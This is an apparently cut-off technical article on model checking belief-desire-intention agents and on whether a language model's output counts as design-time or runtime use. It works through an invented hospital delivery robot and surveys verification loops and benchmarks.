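# Design-time and runtime use of language models in verifiable agents

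## What model checking proves about a decision-making agent

An autonomous agent is a program that chooses its own actions without a person approving each one. Engineers have built such programs for satellites, unmanned aircraft and search robots. Where a wrong choice could hurt someone, successful tests are weak evidence, and engineers may turn to model checking, which is an exhaustive computer search of everything the program could do. A verifiable agent is one whose decisions can be searched this way.

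Developers of verifiable agents can use language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, at design time or at runtime. In design-time use, a language model writes plans, code or specifications, which developers check and finalize before deployment. In runtime use, the deployed agent calls the language model during operation, and the answer can affect what the agent does. How much of a guarantee still holds under either use depends on what the guarantee originally covered, which is easiest to see in an agent without a language model.

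### Beliefs, goals and plans

Much of the work on verifiable agents concerns BDI (belief-desire-intention) agents. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, define beliefs as the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The terms come from the philosophy and psychology of human action, but in a program they refer to data structures. An agent believes a statement if that statement is in its belief base or follows from others that are.

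The agent decides how to act on its beliefs by picking rules, called plans, from its plan library. In Gwendolen, a BDI programming language designed with verification in mind, each plan has a trigger, a guard and a body. The trigger is usually a new goal or belief. The guard lists what must be in the belief base, and what must be absent, for the plan to apply. The body lists the plan's steps. Some steps change beliefs or goals, and others are actions that the agent passes to motors or other equipment.

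A BDI agent works in a loop, which *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) divides into three phases. In the sense phase, the agent collects messages and percepts (pieces of information from outside), updates its beliefs and queues the changes as events. In the deliberation phase, it takes one event from the queue, selects a plan for it, attaches the plan to an intention and picks an intention to advance. In the act phase, it executes one action from the intention it picked.

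Implementations differ in how agents revise their beliefs and choose plans. In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues use a simple rule for belief revision. In each cycle, the agent adds every new percept to its belief base and deletes every belief that no longer appears among the percepts. It tries its plans in the order the programmer wrote them and uses the first one that fits.

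A small invented robot is enough to show how this works. It delivers medicine along a hospital corridor and has three cells to travel. In each cycle it can receive three percepts, in any combination: a person is in its path (p), a person has fallen (f), the delivery is urgent (u). Its plan library holds three rules, R1 to R3, which in Gwendolen's notation look roughly like this:

```
R1   +!deliver : { ~B p, ~B f }  <-  move;
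R2   +!deliver : { B p, ~B f }   <-  stop;
R3   +!deliver : { B f }         <-  call_help;
```

Here `+!deliver` is the goal of making the delivery, `B p` means that p is in the belief base, and `~B p` means that it is not. The sketch omits the bookkeeping that counts cells and closes the goal at the end. Each move takes the robot across one cell, and the run ends when it arrives after the third move. New percepts replace the old beliefs in every cycle, so the robot carries over only its position.

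Three percepts that can each be present or absent give 2³ = 8 combinations per cell, and three cells give 24 decision situations. The guards divide them up without gaps or overlaps:

| What the robot believes | Combinations per cell | Situations in all | Rule | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither p nor f | 2 | 6 | R1 | move |
| p but not f | 2 | 6 | R2 | stop |
| f, with or without p | 4 | 12 | R3 | call help |

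No guard mentions u, so the agent treats urgent and routine deliveries the same way. The two count as separate situations because the agent still receives the percept.

### Runs of a transition system

A model checker needs a transition system, a mathematical object that records every state the agent can be in and every step from one state to another. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024), a paper on a related agent language, gives the textbook definition: a set of states S, a set of actions Act, a transition relation → ⊆ S × Act × S, a set of initial states, a set of final states, a set of atomic propositions, and a labelling function that assigns to each state the propositions true in it. A run starts in an initial state and follows transitions until it reaches a state with no outgoing transition, or continues forever if it never reaches one.

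For the delivery robot, each state combines a cell with a combination of percepts. This gives the 24 decision situations, and "arrived" is one additional state. A run can start in cell 1 with any of the eight combinations. When the robot stops or calls for help, it stays in its cell and the next cycle may bring any of the eight combinations, so the state has eight successors. A move out of cell 1 or cell 2 also has eight successors, all in the next cell, and a move out of cell 3 leads only to "arrived". In total, the model has 25 states and 178 transitions.

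Some of these runs are infinite, because the robot waits for ever if somebody never leaves the corridor. Even over ten cycles there are 8¹⁰ possible sequences of percepts, more than a billion, and no test programme would try them all. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011) point out in *Model checking agent programming languages* that testing is fast but usually not exhaustive, so it cannot guarantee that a property holds throughout a system. A model checker does not have to try each sequence separately, because it records the states it has already visited, and all the runs, however long, pass through the same 25 states.

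### "Always", "eventually" and three properties of the robot

The properties to be checked are stated in temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. Two of these operators matter most for agents. □φ ("always φ") is true at a moment if φ holds then and at every later moment of the run. ◇φ ("eventually φ") is true if φ holds then or at some later moment. Combining them gives □◇φ, which means that φ holds infinitely often.

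A safety property states that something bad never happens, typically □¬bad. A finite run can refute it, because once the robot has hit somebody, no later event can undo that. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, typically ◇good. No finite run can refute it, because the good event might still come in the next step. A checker has to exhibit an infinite run instead, which it can do in a system with finitely many states by finding a loop that the agent could repeat forever.

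A model checker tries to establish that M ⊨ φ ("M satisfies φ"), where M is the transition system and φ is the property. This means that φ is true of every run of M from every initial state, so a single bad run makes the claim false, however unlikely that run is. As Dennis and colleagues explain in their 2011 paper, the checker searches for a run that satisfies the negation of φ. Such a run is a counterexample, and the developer can use it to see how the failure happens. If an exhaustive search finds no counterexample, M ⊨ φ holds.

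We use three properties for the robot, stated in terms of "move", "help" and "arrived". In a given state, "move" is true if the robot chooses to move, "help" is true if it chooses to call for help, and "arrived" is true if it has completed its route.

- φ1, never move while believing p: □¬(B p ∧ move)
- φ2, if f is believed, help is eventually called: □(B f ⇒ ◇help)
- φ3, if the path is clear infinitely often, the robot eventually arrives: □◇(¬B p ∧ ¬B f) ⇒ ◇arrived

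φ1 is a safety property. Of the 24 situations, 12 contain p. In six of them f is absent and R2 selects "stop"; in the other six f is present and R3 selects "call help". The only rule that selects "move" is R1, and its guard excludes p. No reachable state violates φ1, so it holds.

φ2 has the form of a liveness property, since it allows any delay between the belief and the call. The robot in fact needs no delay. R3 applies in all 12 situations that contain f, and it selects the call in the same cycle, so the robot also satisfies the stricter safety property □(B f ⇒ help). Neither version implies that anybody picks up the call.

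φ3 takes a little more argument. Suppose some run never reaches "arrived". Every clear cycle triggers R1 and moves the robot on by one cell, and a third move would complete the route, so this run contains at most two clear cycles. The path is therefore not clear infinitely often, the condition in φ3 is false, and the implication as a whole is true. In any run that does arrive, the second half of φ3 is true anyway.

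Without the condition in φ3, the property would be ◇arrived, and a model checker would refute it with the run in which p is present in cell 1 in every cycle. In that run, R2 selects "stop", so the state repeats and the loop closes after one step. The robot's rules are not at fault, because whether the corridor ever clears depends on the people in it. φ3 therefore includes the corridor clearing as an explicit premise.

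### Checking the program itself

So far we have worked out the transition system by hand from three rules. For a real agent, someone has to construct it, and the guarantee is only as good as the match between the transition system and the program. Bordini and colleagues translated agents written in AgentSpeak, the ancestor of most current BDI languages, into the input languages of existing model checkers. To keep the number of states finite, the user had to set limits in advance on things such as the number of beliefs, pending events and plan instances the agent could hold at once. Yang and Holvoet object that this approach verifies an abstract version of the system rather than the real implementation.

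Program model checking searches the executions of the program itself, without a separate description. The established tool for Java is Java PathFinder (JPF), which contains a special version of the Java virtual machine, the software that runs Java programs. Wherever execution could go more than one way, JPF follows one branch to its end, backtracks to the branching point and follows the next. It also compares states to avoid exploring the same ones again, as *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) describes.

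Agent JPF, or AJPF, extends JPF to BDI agents. Gwendolen's interpreter is written in Java, so AJPF can run a Gwendolen program inside JPF and check properties that refer directly to the agent's mental state. Its property language adds to temporal logic the operators B for beliefs, G for goals, I for intentions, A for actions and P for percepts that hold in the agent's environment. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) defines each operator exactly. For example, "A move" is true if move was the last action to change the environment. A robot that properly crosses an empty cell and then perceives a person ahead satisfies "B p" and "A move" together, so a developer who wrote φ1 as □¬(B p ∧ A move) could get a false alarm. Whether this happens depends on where in the cycle the checker inspects the state, which the interpreter's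 designer decides.

The method is attractive because it checks the same agent program that will be deployed, meaning the agent's plans and initial beliefs. As Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) point out in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, AJPF checks this program offline, so the checking does not slow the agent during operation. The software underneath the program differs in places. According to the MCAPL Project, which distributes AJPF and Gwendolen, the checker saves time by replacing some methods and classes with alternative versions that normal operation does not use. The guarantee therefore also depends on those replacements behaving like the originals, and on the virtual machine.

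The main practical drawback of AJPF is that it is slow. Its developers called it "relatively slow" in 2011, and Yang and Holvoet cite a property that took 9 hours to verify in AJPF and 65 seconds in Spin, which requires the program to be translated first. A developer may therefore have to accept a much longer wait to verify the program itself rather than a translation. This is often practical for a decision-making component with few rules and few percepts.

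### Why the guarantee is about beliefs

A program's behaviour also depends on input from its environment, and a physical environment such as a hospital corridor has no source code to check. Dennis and colleagues examine the agent's program to find out which percepts it can receive, then have the model checker explore every possible combination of them. To do this, they connect the agent to a stand-in environment that supplies the relevant percepts at random. At each random choice, AJPF explores both outcomes, whereas a single test run would try only one. This produces the delivery robot's eight combinations per cell.

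The stand-in environment is an over-approximation, which means it allows every sequence of percepts that the real corridor could produce and many that it could not, such as a person who falls and is gone a cycle later. If φ1 holds for all of these sequences, it holds for the real ones. A language model can be replaced in the same way, by a stand-in that allows any answer. A failure is harder to interpret, because the counterexample may depend on a sequence that never occurs. The developer can then add an explicit assumption about the environment, as φ3 does. Exploring every sequence also takes more computation as percepts are added, because each yes-or-no percept doubles the number of combinations, and twenty percepts give more than a million combinations per cycle.

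However, model checking cannot establish from any combination of percepts whether those percepts are correct. Dennis and colleagues therefore replace the usual safety claim □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", with □B¬bad, where B refers to the agent's beliefs. They read the new formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". Strictly, that would be □¬B bad, and the two formulas differ when the agent has no belief either way. The change that matters for safety is that both formulas concern the contents of the agent's belief base.

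Suppose a patient steps into the corridor and the delivery robot's camera misses her, so p does not enter the belief base. R1 applies and the robot moves into her. φ1 is still true of this run because the robot never selected "move" while believing p. The model checker's result is therefore correct, and the agent acted correctly given its beliefs.

Fisher and colleagues defend this limitation on two grounds. First, nobody can build an exact model of the real world, so a proof about real outcomes would rest on assumptions buried in an approximation. Second, people judge one another in a similar way, by whether somebody made the safest decision the available information allowed. A belief-relative property separates an agent that causes harm because its information is bad from one that chooses an action despite information that it is dangerous. The second argument seems more persuasive for assigning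 fault than for preventing injury, since a better camera would have done more for the patient on the floor than a proof about the agent's beliefs. They accept that the accuracy of those beliefs needs separate analysis, often with different techniques.

A proof about an agent's beliefs can be extended to facts about the world if the assumptions connecting the two are stated. Dennis and colleagues show this with a robot that searches for a buried person on a three-by-three grid. AJPF verified that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. They then assumed that the robot believes it sees a human exactly when it shares a square with one, that it believes it is in a square exactly when it is there, and that the human stays put. From the verified property and these assumptions, a theorem prover derived that the robot will eventually find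 the human. The proof fails without the assumption that the human stays put, because the robot and the human might keep missing each other. For the delivery robot, the corresponding assumption is that p is in the belief base whenever a person is in the path, up to and including the moment of the move. Together with φ1, this implies that the robot never moves while a person is in its path.

Trying to prove guarantees about beliefs still catches real errors. In work on a satellite controller, Fisher and colleagues tried to verify that the agent would, under suitable conditions, always return to its planned path. The attempt failed and exposed several bugs. One occurred when a request to move elsewhere arrived while the satellite was correcting its course. The agent's goals and plans interacted so that it could try to travel to two places at once. Better sensors would not have helped, because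 the fault lay entirely in the decision-making.

None of these checks depends on who or what wrote the rules. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, a sampling procedure draws one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Because the draw is random, the same request can produce different text the next time.

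## What makes a use of a language model design-time or runtime

If a language model writes R1 to R3 and the developers run AJPF on them before loading them onto the delivery robot, this is design-time use. If the robot queries a language model for an action in every cycle and carries out the reply, this is runtime use. Many real systems are harder to classify. The names are a poor guide because they suggest calendar periods, but whether a check covers a language model's output depends on the order of events.

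### The order of output, check and first use

In most cases, a use of a language model is design-time if every model output that can influence the agent exists before the check, the check comes before deployment, and no later output can enter what the agent executes. If later output can enter what the agent executes, the use is runtime.

Runtime use covers two quite different situations, since the agent may or may not check the reply before acting on it. This gives three classes:

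| Class | Order of events | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Checked and fixed | output, check, deployment, first use | Developers check R1 to R3 and load them |
| Checked in operation | deployment, output, check, first use | The robot requests a new rule and checks it before using it |
| Unchecked in operation | deployment, output, first use | The robot requests an action and carries it out |

The check in the table is a check against the specification, the formally stated properties that the agent must satisfy. It has to cover the agent as it will run. Suppose the robot asks for a rule to speed up urgent deliveries and receives this one:

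```
R4   +!deliver : { B u }  <-  move;
```

If the robot puts R4 at the top of its plan library, R4 applies whenever the delivery is urgent. In 6 of the 24 situations a person is also in the path, so the robot moves while believing p, which violates φ1. A check before first use would find this, and the robot could discard the rule. At the bottom of the library R4 would do no harm, because the guards of R1 to R3 cover every situation and the robot would never reach it. The earlier proof of φ1 remains correct in both cases, but it applies only to the library without R4.

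Some outputs fall into none of the three classes. If developers load a language model's rules into a robot without checking them, or let the model tidy the rules after the check, this is not runtime use, because the robot does not call the model in operation. It is not design-time use either, because no check covers the rules the robot runs.

The whole design-time sequence can take a single afternoon. *Metadata-Driven AI* (Pawlak, Sulejmani and Cabot, 2026) describes a data-analysis tool tested on 10,000 reports of aircraft hitting birds and other wildlife. The user asks which five species caused the most damage. The tool sends a language model a 4-kilobyte description of the table, without its rows, and receives a short program, which it runs on the user's machine. After the user reads and approves the code, the tool stores it. When the next year's reports arrive, the stored program produces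 a new ranking without calling the language model.

Every run after the approval relies on an output the user has already checked, perhaps only minutes earlier. The first run does not, because the tool executes the program on the real data before the user approves it. The user also checks the output by reading it, not by proving it correct. Compiled AI, a related system that Pawlak and colleagues discuss, applies security, syntax, execution and accuracy checks before it deploys any generated code. Both systems follow the design-time order for later runs, but the strength of the guarantee depends on the check.

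### Training, randomness and methods of verification

Training sets a language model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its probabilities. Inference is any later use of the trained model to produce text. Design-time use and runtime use are both inference. A robot that queries a model from a hospital corridor uses it at runtime, even if the supplier has permanently frozen the weights, because the model produces each answer only when the robot queries it.

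Randomness also does not determine whether a use is design-time or runtime. Many language models have a temperature setting, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero, the sampling procedure always takes the most probable token. Even if this made every answer repeatable, nobody would have checked the answer to a request that the robot had not yet sent. Runtime use would become design-time use only if developers collected and checked the answers in advance. Generating fifty plan libraries at a high temperature, then picking one and checking it, would still be design-time use.

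Verification can also be static or dynamic. Static verification analyzes what a program could do, while dynamic verification examines its actual runs. Either can happen before or after deployment. Developers test software before releasing it, and an agent can statically check a new plan while it is working. Testing the agent on a thousand simulated deliveries before release would follow the order of events that design-time use requires, but it would be weaker evidence for φ1 than AJPF's search.

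### Verifying an agent during operation without a language model

The term "runtime verification" makes it easy to confuse when verification runs with when a language model runs. Researchers have developed methods for verifying BDI agents both before and during operation without a language model.

Izzo, Qu and Veres (2018) describe one such method in *A stochastically verifiable autonomous control architecture with reasoning*. Their agents run on an architecture called LISA (Limited Instruction Set Agent). Developers write the agent's program in sEnglish, a notation that resembles English, and a conventional script translates it for PRISM, a model checker that computes probabilities. The example is an unmanned boat that searches an area for mines. More than one plan can fit the boat's situation, so PRISM considers every way of choosing among them. In a model with 270,268 states, the lowest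 probability of completing the mission within 100 steps was about 0.64. Building the model took 38 seconds and answering the query about 2.

Izzo and colleagues propose that the agent keep this model and query it again during operation, starting from its current state, so that it can select the plan most likely to succeed. This changes what the boat does, but it still chooses from the plans its developers gave it. The 0.64 figure already allows for any choice among those plans, so choosing this way cannot lower the probability below that, provided the model's probabilities are accurate.

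Farrell, Ferrando and Xu (2025), in *Quantitative Operational Monitoring for BDI Agents*, also explore all of an agent's behaviours before deployment. During operation, a separate program observes the agent without blocking any of its actions. It updates the transition system with what has happened and recalculates, for example, the probability of completing a task given the plan the agent has selected. This avoids rebuilding the transition system, which is usually the step that takes the most computation. The short paper gives no measurements of the method's speed.

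If a language model wrote the boat's plans before the developers ran PRISM, that would be design-time use, even though verification would continue at sea. It would be runtime use if the boat used a language model to choose a plan, even if all the verification had finished in the harbour.

### The disappearing boundary

Verification during operation belongs to the wider field of self-adaptive software, which changes its own behaviour as circumstances change. *The Disappearing Boundary Between Development-time and Run-time* (Baresi and Ghezzi, 2010) argues that the two periods are no longer clearly separate. Ghezzi explains why in *Issues of Adaptable Software for Open-World Requirements*. Requirements and surroundings change while software is running, and many applications depend on services that other organizations own. Engineers therefore have only partial knowledge at development time and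 have to continue verification at run time. Ghezzi's keynote summary, *The fading boundary between development time and run time*, adds that the running system should keep its models up to date and use them to check its requirements after each change.

*Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* shows how this can work in a medical-assistance system, which analyses a patient's data and sometimes sends an alarm as a result. If the analysis service has failure rate y and the alarm service has failure rate x, the probability that a request for analysis leads to a failed alarm is (1 − y) × 0.12 × x. Engineers can derive this formula once, before deployment, and the system can insert the measured failure rates as it runs. With invented rates of 5 percent for y and 1 percent for x, the probability is 0.114 percent. If x rises to 5 percent, the probability rises to 0.57 percent,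 which may exceed the permitted limit although nobody has changed the program.

Checking can also be easier at runtime. According to *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015), engineers at development time have to reason about all possible states and can only estimate some values, such as network delay. During operation, some of these values become known, and the analysis can focus on the current state and a few neighbouring ones.

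These are strong arguments against any definition based on project phases. If the delivery robot receives new rules every night, development has no single end date. The definition by order still works if we apply it to each set of rules separately and treat the moment the robot receives a set as its deployment. However, this blurs the line between "checked and fixed" and "checked in operation", because a rule that developers install overnight and a rule that the robot requests during its shift can both be generated, then checked, then used for the first time.

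The remaining difference is where the change takes place. In *Software Engineering Processes for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Andersson, Baresi and colleagues call a change activity off-line if it happens outside the self-adaptive system and on-line if the system performs it internally. In these terms, the language model is off-line in design-time use and on-line in runtime use. The distinction between checked and unchecked outputs is sharper, because each output either passed a check before its first use or did not.

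Baresi and Ghezzi's argument also points to a limit of design-time use. A check can cover every rule and still lose its value when the surroundings change. In an example from Pawlak and colleagues, a new file reports repair costs in thousands of dollars. The column names are still correct, so the stored program runs, but its totals are a thousand times too small.

### Five hard cases

The table below applies the definition to five cases that are easy to misjudge. An artifact is anything a language model wrote that the agent will use, whether a plan, a program or a specification.

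| Case | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent replays stored answers from a table | Design-time, if developers checked the complete table before deployment | A missing entry triggers a call to the language model |
| A fixed workflow calls a language model for one field | Runtime | The field can no longer affect behaviour |
| A language model rewrites an artifact after a failure | Design-time, if developers check and redeploy it | The agent obtains and installs the new artifact itself |
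| A language model reviews the agent before release | Design-time, if a separate check follows | The language model's approval replaces that check |
| A supplier silently updates the language model | The class stays the same | Nothing, but in runtime use earlier test results may no longer apply |

The delivery robot would need only eight stored answers, one for each combination of percepts, because its choice of action does not depend on its position. Developers could ask a language model for all eight, check the table as they would any other program, and load it. This would be design-time use, even though the robot would follow the model's answers all day. If an answer were missing from the table and the robot asked the model for it, that would be runtime use. It would still be runtime use if the robot saved the answer and reused it, because saving an answer does not check it.

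A workflow with one open field looks close to design-time use because the program controls every step, but it is runtime use if the model's output influences what the agent does. *Toward a Requirements-Driven Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Developing Trustworthy AI Agent Systems* (Banihashemi, Lespérance and Liaskos, 2026) applies this design to scheduling meetings. A symbolic program decides whom to contact and when. Developers can search for an execution in which the program looks for a meeting time before collecting constraints from all the important participants. A language model reads each emailed reply and extracts three lists of time slots: available, preferred and possible if need be. These lists influence the time of the meeting, so the model is used at runtime.

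Whether this runtime use is checked in operation or unchecked depends on the property. Banihashemi and colleagues have the language model return its answer in a formal notation, so the program can check it against constraints. Such a check could reject a slot in the middle of the night. But if a participant writes that any day except Tuesday is fine and the language model lists Tuesday as available, the answer may still satisfy every formal constraint. The output is therefore checked in operation for whether meetings take place during the day, but unchecked for whether the time suits everyone.

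When an artifact fails, whether its repair counts as design-time or runtime use depends on who puts the replacement into service. The tool that Pawlak and colleagues describe checks before each run that the columns its stored program needs are present. If somebody has renamed one, the run stops, and a short session with the language model repairs the program. This is a new round of design-time use if the user checks the repaired program before relying on it, because the old approval applied only to the old program. An agent that makes the repair itself is using the model at runtime and needs a check of its own. *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* reports that the computer scientist John Rushby took this position on software in general, holding that any reconfiguration at runtime requires certification of the new configuration.

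Andersson and colleagues describe a more cautious kind of repair, which needs no language model. When an operation fails, the software tries equivalent operations from a list that developers prepared, such as adding two items one at a time instead of together. If nothing on the list works, the software reports the failure and developers take over. A language model could help write such a list at design time, if developers checked the entries before release.

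A language model that only reviews the agent before release can still influence it, because developers may change the rules in response to its comments. This does not weaken the guarantee if they then run AJPF on the final version. But if they skip AJPF because the language model found no faults, its approval is an output that determines what goes onto the robot, with no later check. This use does not meet the definition of design-time use, even though the robot never calls a language model.

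A supplier that hosts a language model can replace it with a new version without telling customers. In design-time use, the deployed robot keeps its existing rules, and developers would notice a difference only when they next asked for new ones. In runtime use, the robot's next answer comes from a version that its developers may never have tested. If the robot checks each new rule against φ1 before using it, the check still works, because it examines the rule itself and doesn't rely on the model's past performance. If the robot acts on answers directly, the earlier tests covered only the old version, and the developers may not know that they need to repeat them.

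## Why a checked program can be trusted although its author cannot

AJPF reaches the same result for R1 to R3 whether an engineer or a language model wrote them, because neither the transition system nor the property records who wrote the rules. Developers can therefore accept rules from a source that is often wrong, as long as they reliably check the rules before the robot uses them.

The full argument for design-time use needs five premises:

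1. Whether a program satisfies a specification depends only on the program and the specification.
2. The checker is sound, meaning that a property holds whenever the checker reports that it holds.
3. The agent runs the same program that the checker examined.
4. The specification expresses what the developers meant.
5. The environment assumed in the check allows everything the real environment can do.

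If all five are true, the deployed agent behaves as its developers intended. The first is true by definition, but any of the others could be false. The stand-in corridor showed what the fifth requires, and the fourth is harder to defend when a language model also writes the specification. The remaining two are soundness and the match between the checked program and the running one, and a language model can put both at risk.

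A sound checker never accepts an incorrect program, but it may reject a correct one or run out of time. Either failure makes more work for the developers but doesn't put an unsafe program on the robot.

### Older versions of the idea

Computer scientists checked the output of untrusted sources long before language models existed. In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code for computers that receive programs from unknown suppliers. The supplier attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the recipient's safety rules, such as never reading memory outside its own area. The recipient runs a small proof checker on the program and its proof. Checking the proof is mechanical even if finding it is hard, and the recipient does not need to know anything about the supplier.

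In 1998, Amir Pnueli and colleagues proposed translation validation for compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine code. Proving that a compiler is correct for every possible input is a large project, and engineers may have to repeat much of it when the compiler changes. Translation validation instead checks after each compilation that the output behaves like the input. Nobody knows how to prove a language model correct for every request, so checking each output is the realistic option.

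Certifying algorithms return evidence with each answer. For example, a program that tests whether 8,051 is prime can output "no" along with the factorization 83 × 97. Anyone can confirm this by multiplying, without knowing how the program found the factors.

*PRISM* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2025) reports that full use of proof-carrying code in industrial pipelines is still limited and that most industrial code generators produce no machine-checkable certificate. AJPF also requires developers to trust far more code than the original scheme does, because it is a whole model checker running on a modified Java virtual machine rather than a small proof checker.

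### Generate, check and repair

A language model's first draft often fails the check, so developers use a loop. They write the specification, the language model drafts a program, and the checker either accepts the draft or returns a counterexample. The language model then uses the counterexample to revise the draft.

Suppose the developers of the delivery robot ask for a plan library that satisfies φ1 to φ3 and gives priority to urgent deliveries. The language model returns R1 to R3 with a new rule at the top:

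```
D1   +!deliver : { B u, ~B f }  <-  move;
```

At the top of the library, the rule violates φ1 as R4 did, this time in the 3 situations where p and u are present and f is absent. AJPF returns a run that starts in cell 1 with the percepts {p, u}. The rule sounds reasonable because it keeps the robot moving when the delivery is urgent and nobody has fallen.

This counterexample does not guarantee a good repair. The language model might leave the guard unchanged and change D1's action from "move" to "stop". φ1 would then hold, but φ3 would fail, because if the percepts are {u} in every cycle, the path is always clear and the robot never leaves cell 1. Developers therefore need to recheck every property after each repair, including those that the previous draft satisfied.

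AJPF returns the new counterexample, and this time the language model adds the missing condition:

```
D1   +!deliver : { B u, ~B p, ~B f }  <-  move;
```

All three properties now hold. However, D1 is redundant, because R1 already moves the robot in every situation where D1 applies. AJPF reports no error because the specification doesn't forbid unnecessary rules or require urgent deliveries to be faster.

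In *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability*, Berzack and Katz (2025) used such a loop to build an agent for Connect4, a game in which two players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four of their own. They used scenario-based programming, which divides a program into small independent behaviours, called scenarios, that can request, wait for or block events. One scenario might block illegal moves while another requests a winning move. A language model wrote the scenarios one at a time, and Berzack and Katz reviewed each before adding it.

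Berzack and Katz then ran a model checker to find games that the agent's opponent could still win. One counterexample showed three of the opponent's discs on a diagonal with an empty slot at each end, so the agent could block only one of the two winning moves. The language model could not identify the problem from the game, but after they explained it, the language model wrote a scenario that prevented this kind of attack.

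The full game has too many states for Berzack and Katz's model checker, so they fixed the first moves of both players in six different ways and proved that the agent wins from each resulting position, whatever its opponent does next. They have no proof for other openings and acknowledge that the agent may lose some games. The agent also won every match against three existing programs, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agent and two of those programs always play the same way, so repeating a match between them produces the same game.

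For the delivery robot, a comparable result would be a proof of φ1 for runs that start in cell 3. Such a proof can be sound and still leave most of the corridor unchecked. A report that the agent "passed verification" would be misleading unless it also gave the starting positions.

### How many rounds the loop needs

Nothing described so far guarantees that the loop ends. In *The 4/δ Bound*, Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025) derive the average number of attempts for a loop with four stages. The language model writes code, a compiler accepts it, the system finds loop invariants (statements that stay true each time a loop in the code repeats), and an SMT solver, which automatically decides logical formulas about data such as numbers and arrays, completes the proof. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and after a failure the system retries that stage.

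An event with probability δ takes 1/δ attempts on average, so four stages take 4/δ. That is 8 attempts if δ is 0.5 and 40 if δ is 0.1. For any δ above zero, the loop eventually succeeds with probability 1.

The derivation assumes that δ is the same for all four stages and never changes, that earlier failures don't affect the next attempt, and that the system never has to return to an earlier stage. The delivery robot's loop breaks the second assumption, because it sends back a counterexample in order to change the next attempt. It can also break the third, because a failed proof can show that the code is wrong, which would send the system back to the first stage.

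Dantas and colleagues report more than 90,000 trials in which every run succeeded and the averages closely matched 4/δ. But these trials used no language model or verifier. In each one, a computer added four random numbers drawn from the assumed distribution, and the whole experiment took about a tenth of a second. The trials therefore confirm the arithmetic but not the assumptions. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that validation with real language models is future work.

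The most important assumption to question is probably that δ is constant. Suppose half of a batch of tasks succeed on nine attempts out of ten, while the other half are impossible because their specifications contradict themselves. The measured success rate for single attempts is then 45 percent. If that rate applied to each task, every task would finish fairly soon, but half of them never will. Dantas and colleagues collect success rates from earlier studies, ranging from 0.36 to 0.88, but these cannot rule out this problem because they are averages over many tasks.

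Even where the assumptions hold, 4/δ is an average, so it would make a poor time limit. When δ is 0.5, the average is 8 attempts, but about 36 percent of runs need more. The paper's formula for bounding the probability of long runs is too optimistic. With the usual row-sum norm, it puts the probability of needing more than 8 attempts at no more than about 3 percent, because it leaves out the many ways failures can be spread over four stages.

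Developers can still limit the number of rounds, as long as no program goes onto the robot when the limit is reached. The limit then affects how often they get a usable program but not whether an accepted program is safe.

### How often language models produce code that passes

Most measurements of this success rate come from languages with built-in verification. In Dafny, a programmer writes a program with its specification and some hints for the proof, and an SMT solver tries to complete the proof. Verus works similarly for Rust programs. In Lean, a proof assistant, the author supplies a more explicit proof, and a small core program called the kernel checks each step.

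The DafnyBench benchmark contains 782 programs with their proof hints removed, and a language model has to restore enough of them for Dafny to accept the program. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from about 68 percent in the original study to about 89 percent in a later one. In the later study, about 96 percent of the problems were solved by at least one of the language models tested.

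Writing both the program and the proof is harder than writing the proof alone. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), the largest benchmark for this task has more than 12,000 problems in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and the reported success rate for Lean was 27 percent when the benchmark appeared. *AlgoVeri* (2026) compares language models' errors in the three languages. In Dafny, the models soon resolve their syntax errors and can work on the proof. In Verus, syntax and type errors persist, and in Lean the models often cite theorems that do not exist.

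These rates are for particular language models and go out of date quickly. More recently, *Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) introduced a language in which people write only specifications. A conventional program translates each specification into Dafny proof obligations, which are individual statements to be proved, and a language model then writes the code and the proofs. The researchers gave Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra specifications for a Sudoku solver, a data compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language. Both models met all 256 obligations. This shows that current language models can complete substantial programs of this kind, but three specifications that the researchers chose themselves are not enough to estimate a general success rate.

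Djinnlang also limits what the language model can decide. A specification q relates each permitted input x to acceptable outputs o, and the language model has to prove that no input has two different ones:

∀x, o₁, o₂. pre(x) ∧ q(x, o₁) ∧ q(x, o₂) ⇒ o₁ = o₂

pre(x) means that x is a permitted input. A second obligation requires at least one acceptable output for every such x, so a contradictory specification fails. The delivery robot's specification would not meet the first obligation, because φ1 to φ3 would still hold if R2 called for help instead of stopping. The specification leaves this choice to whoever writes the rules. Djinnlang's rule would require the developers to make it themselves.

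The proofs cover outputs but not speed or memory. GPT-6 Astra's first version of the compressor passed every check, then crashed on all three test files because it ran out of stack space, the memory that programs use to track function calls. After a round of optimization, it processed all three. On the hardest Sudoku puzzles, the optimized solver from Claude Fable 5.1 took 0.13 seconds and the one from GPT-6 Astra took 47.8 seconds, although both satisfied the same specification. Henniger and colleagues estimate that Claude Fable 5.1's three programs, which were faster, cost $1,026 to produce, while GPT-6 Astra's three cost $47.

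### When the checker is wrong

With a perfectly sound checker, a language model's success rate affects only time and money. With an imperfect one, it also affects safety. Let c be the share of drafts that are correct and e the share of wrong drafts that the checker accepts by mistake. If the checker accepts every correct draft, the share of accepted drafts that are wrong is

(1 − c)e / (c + (1 − c)e).

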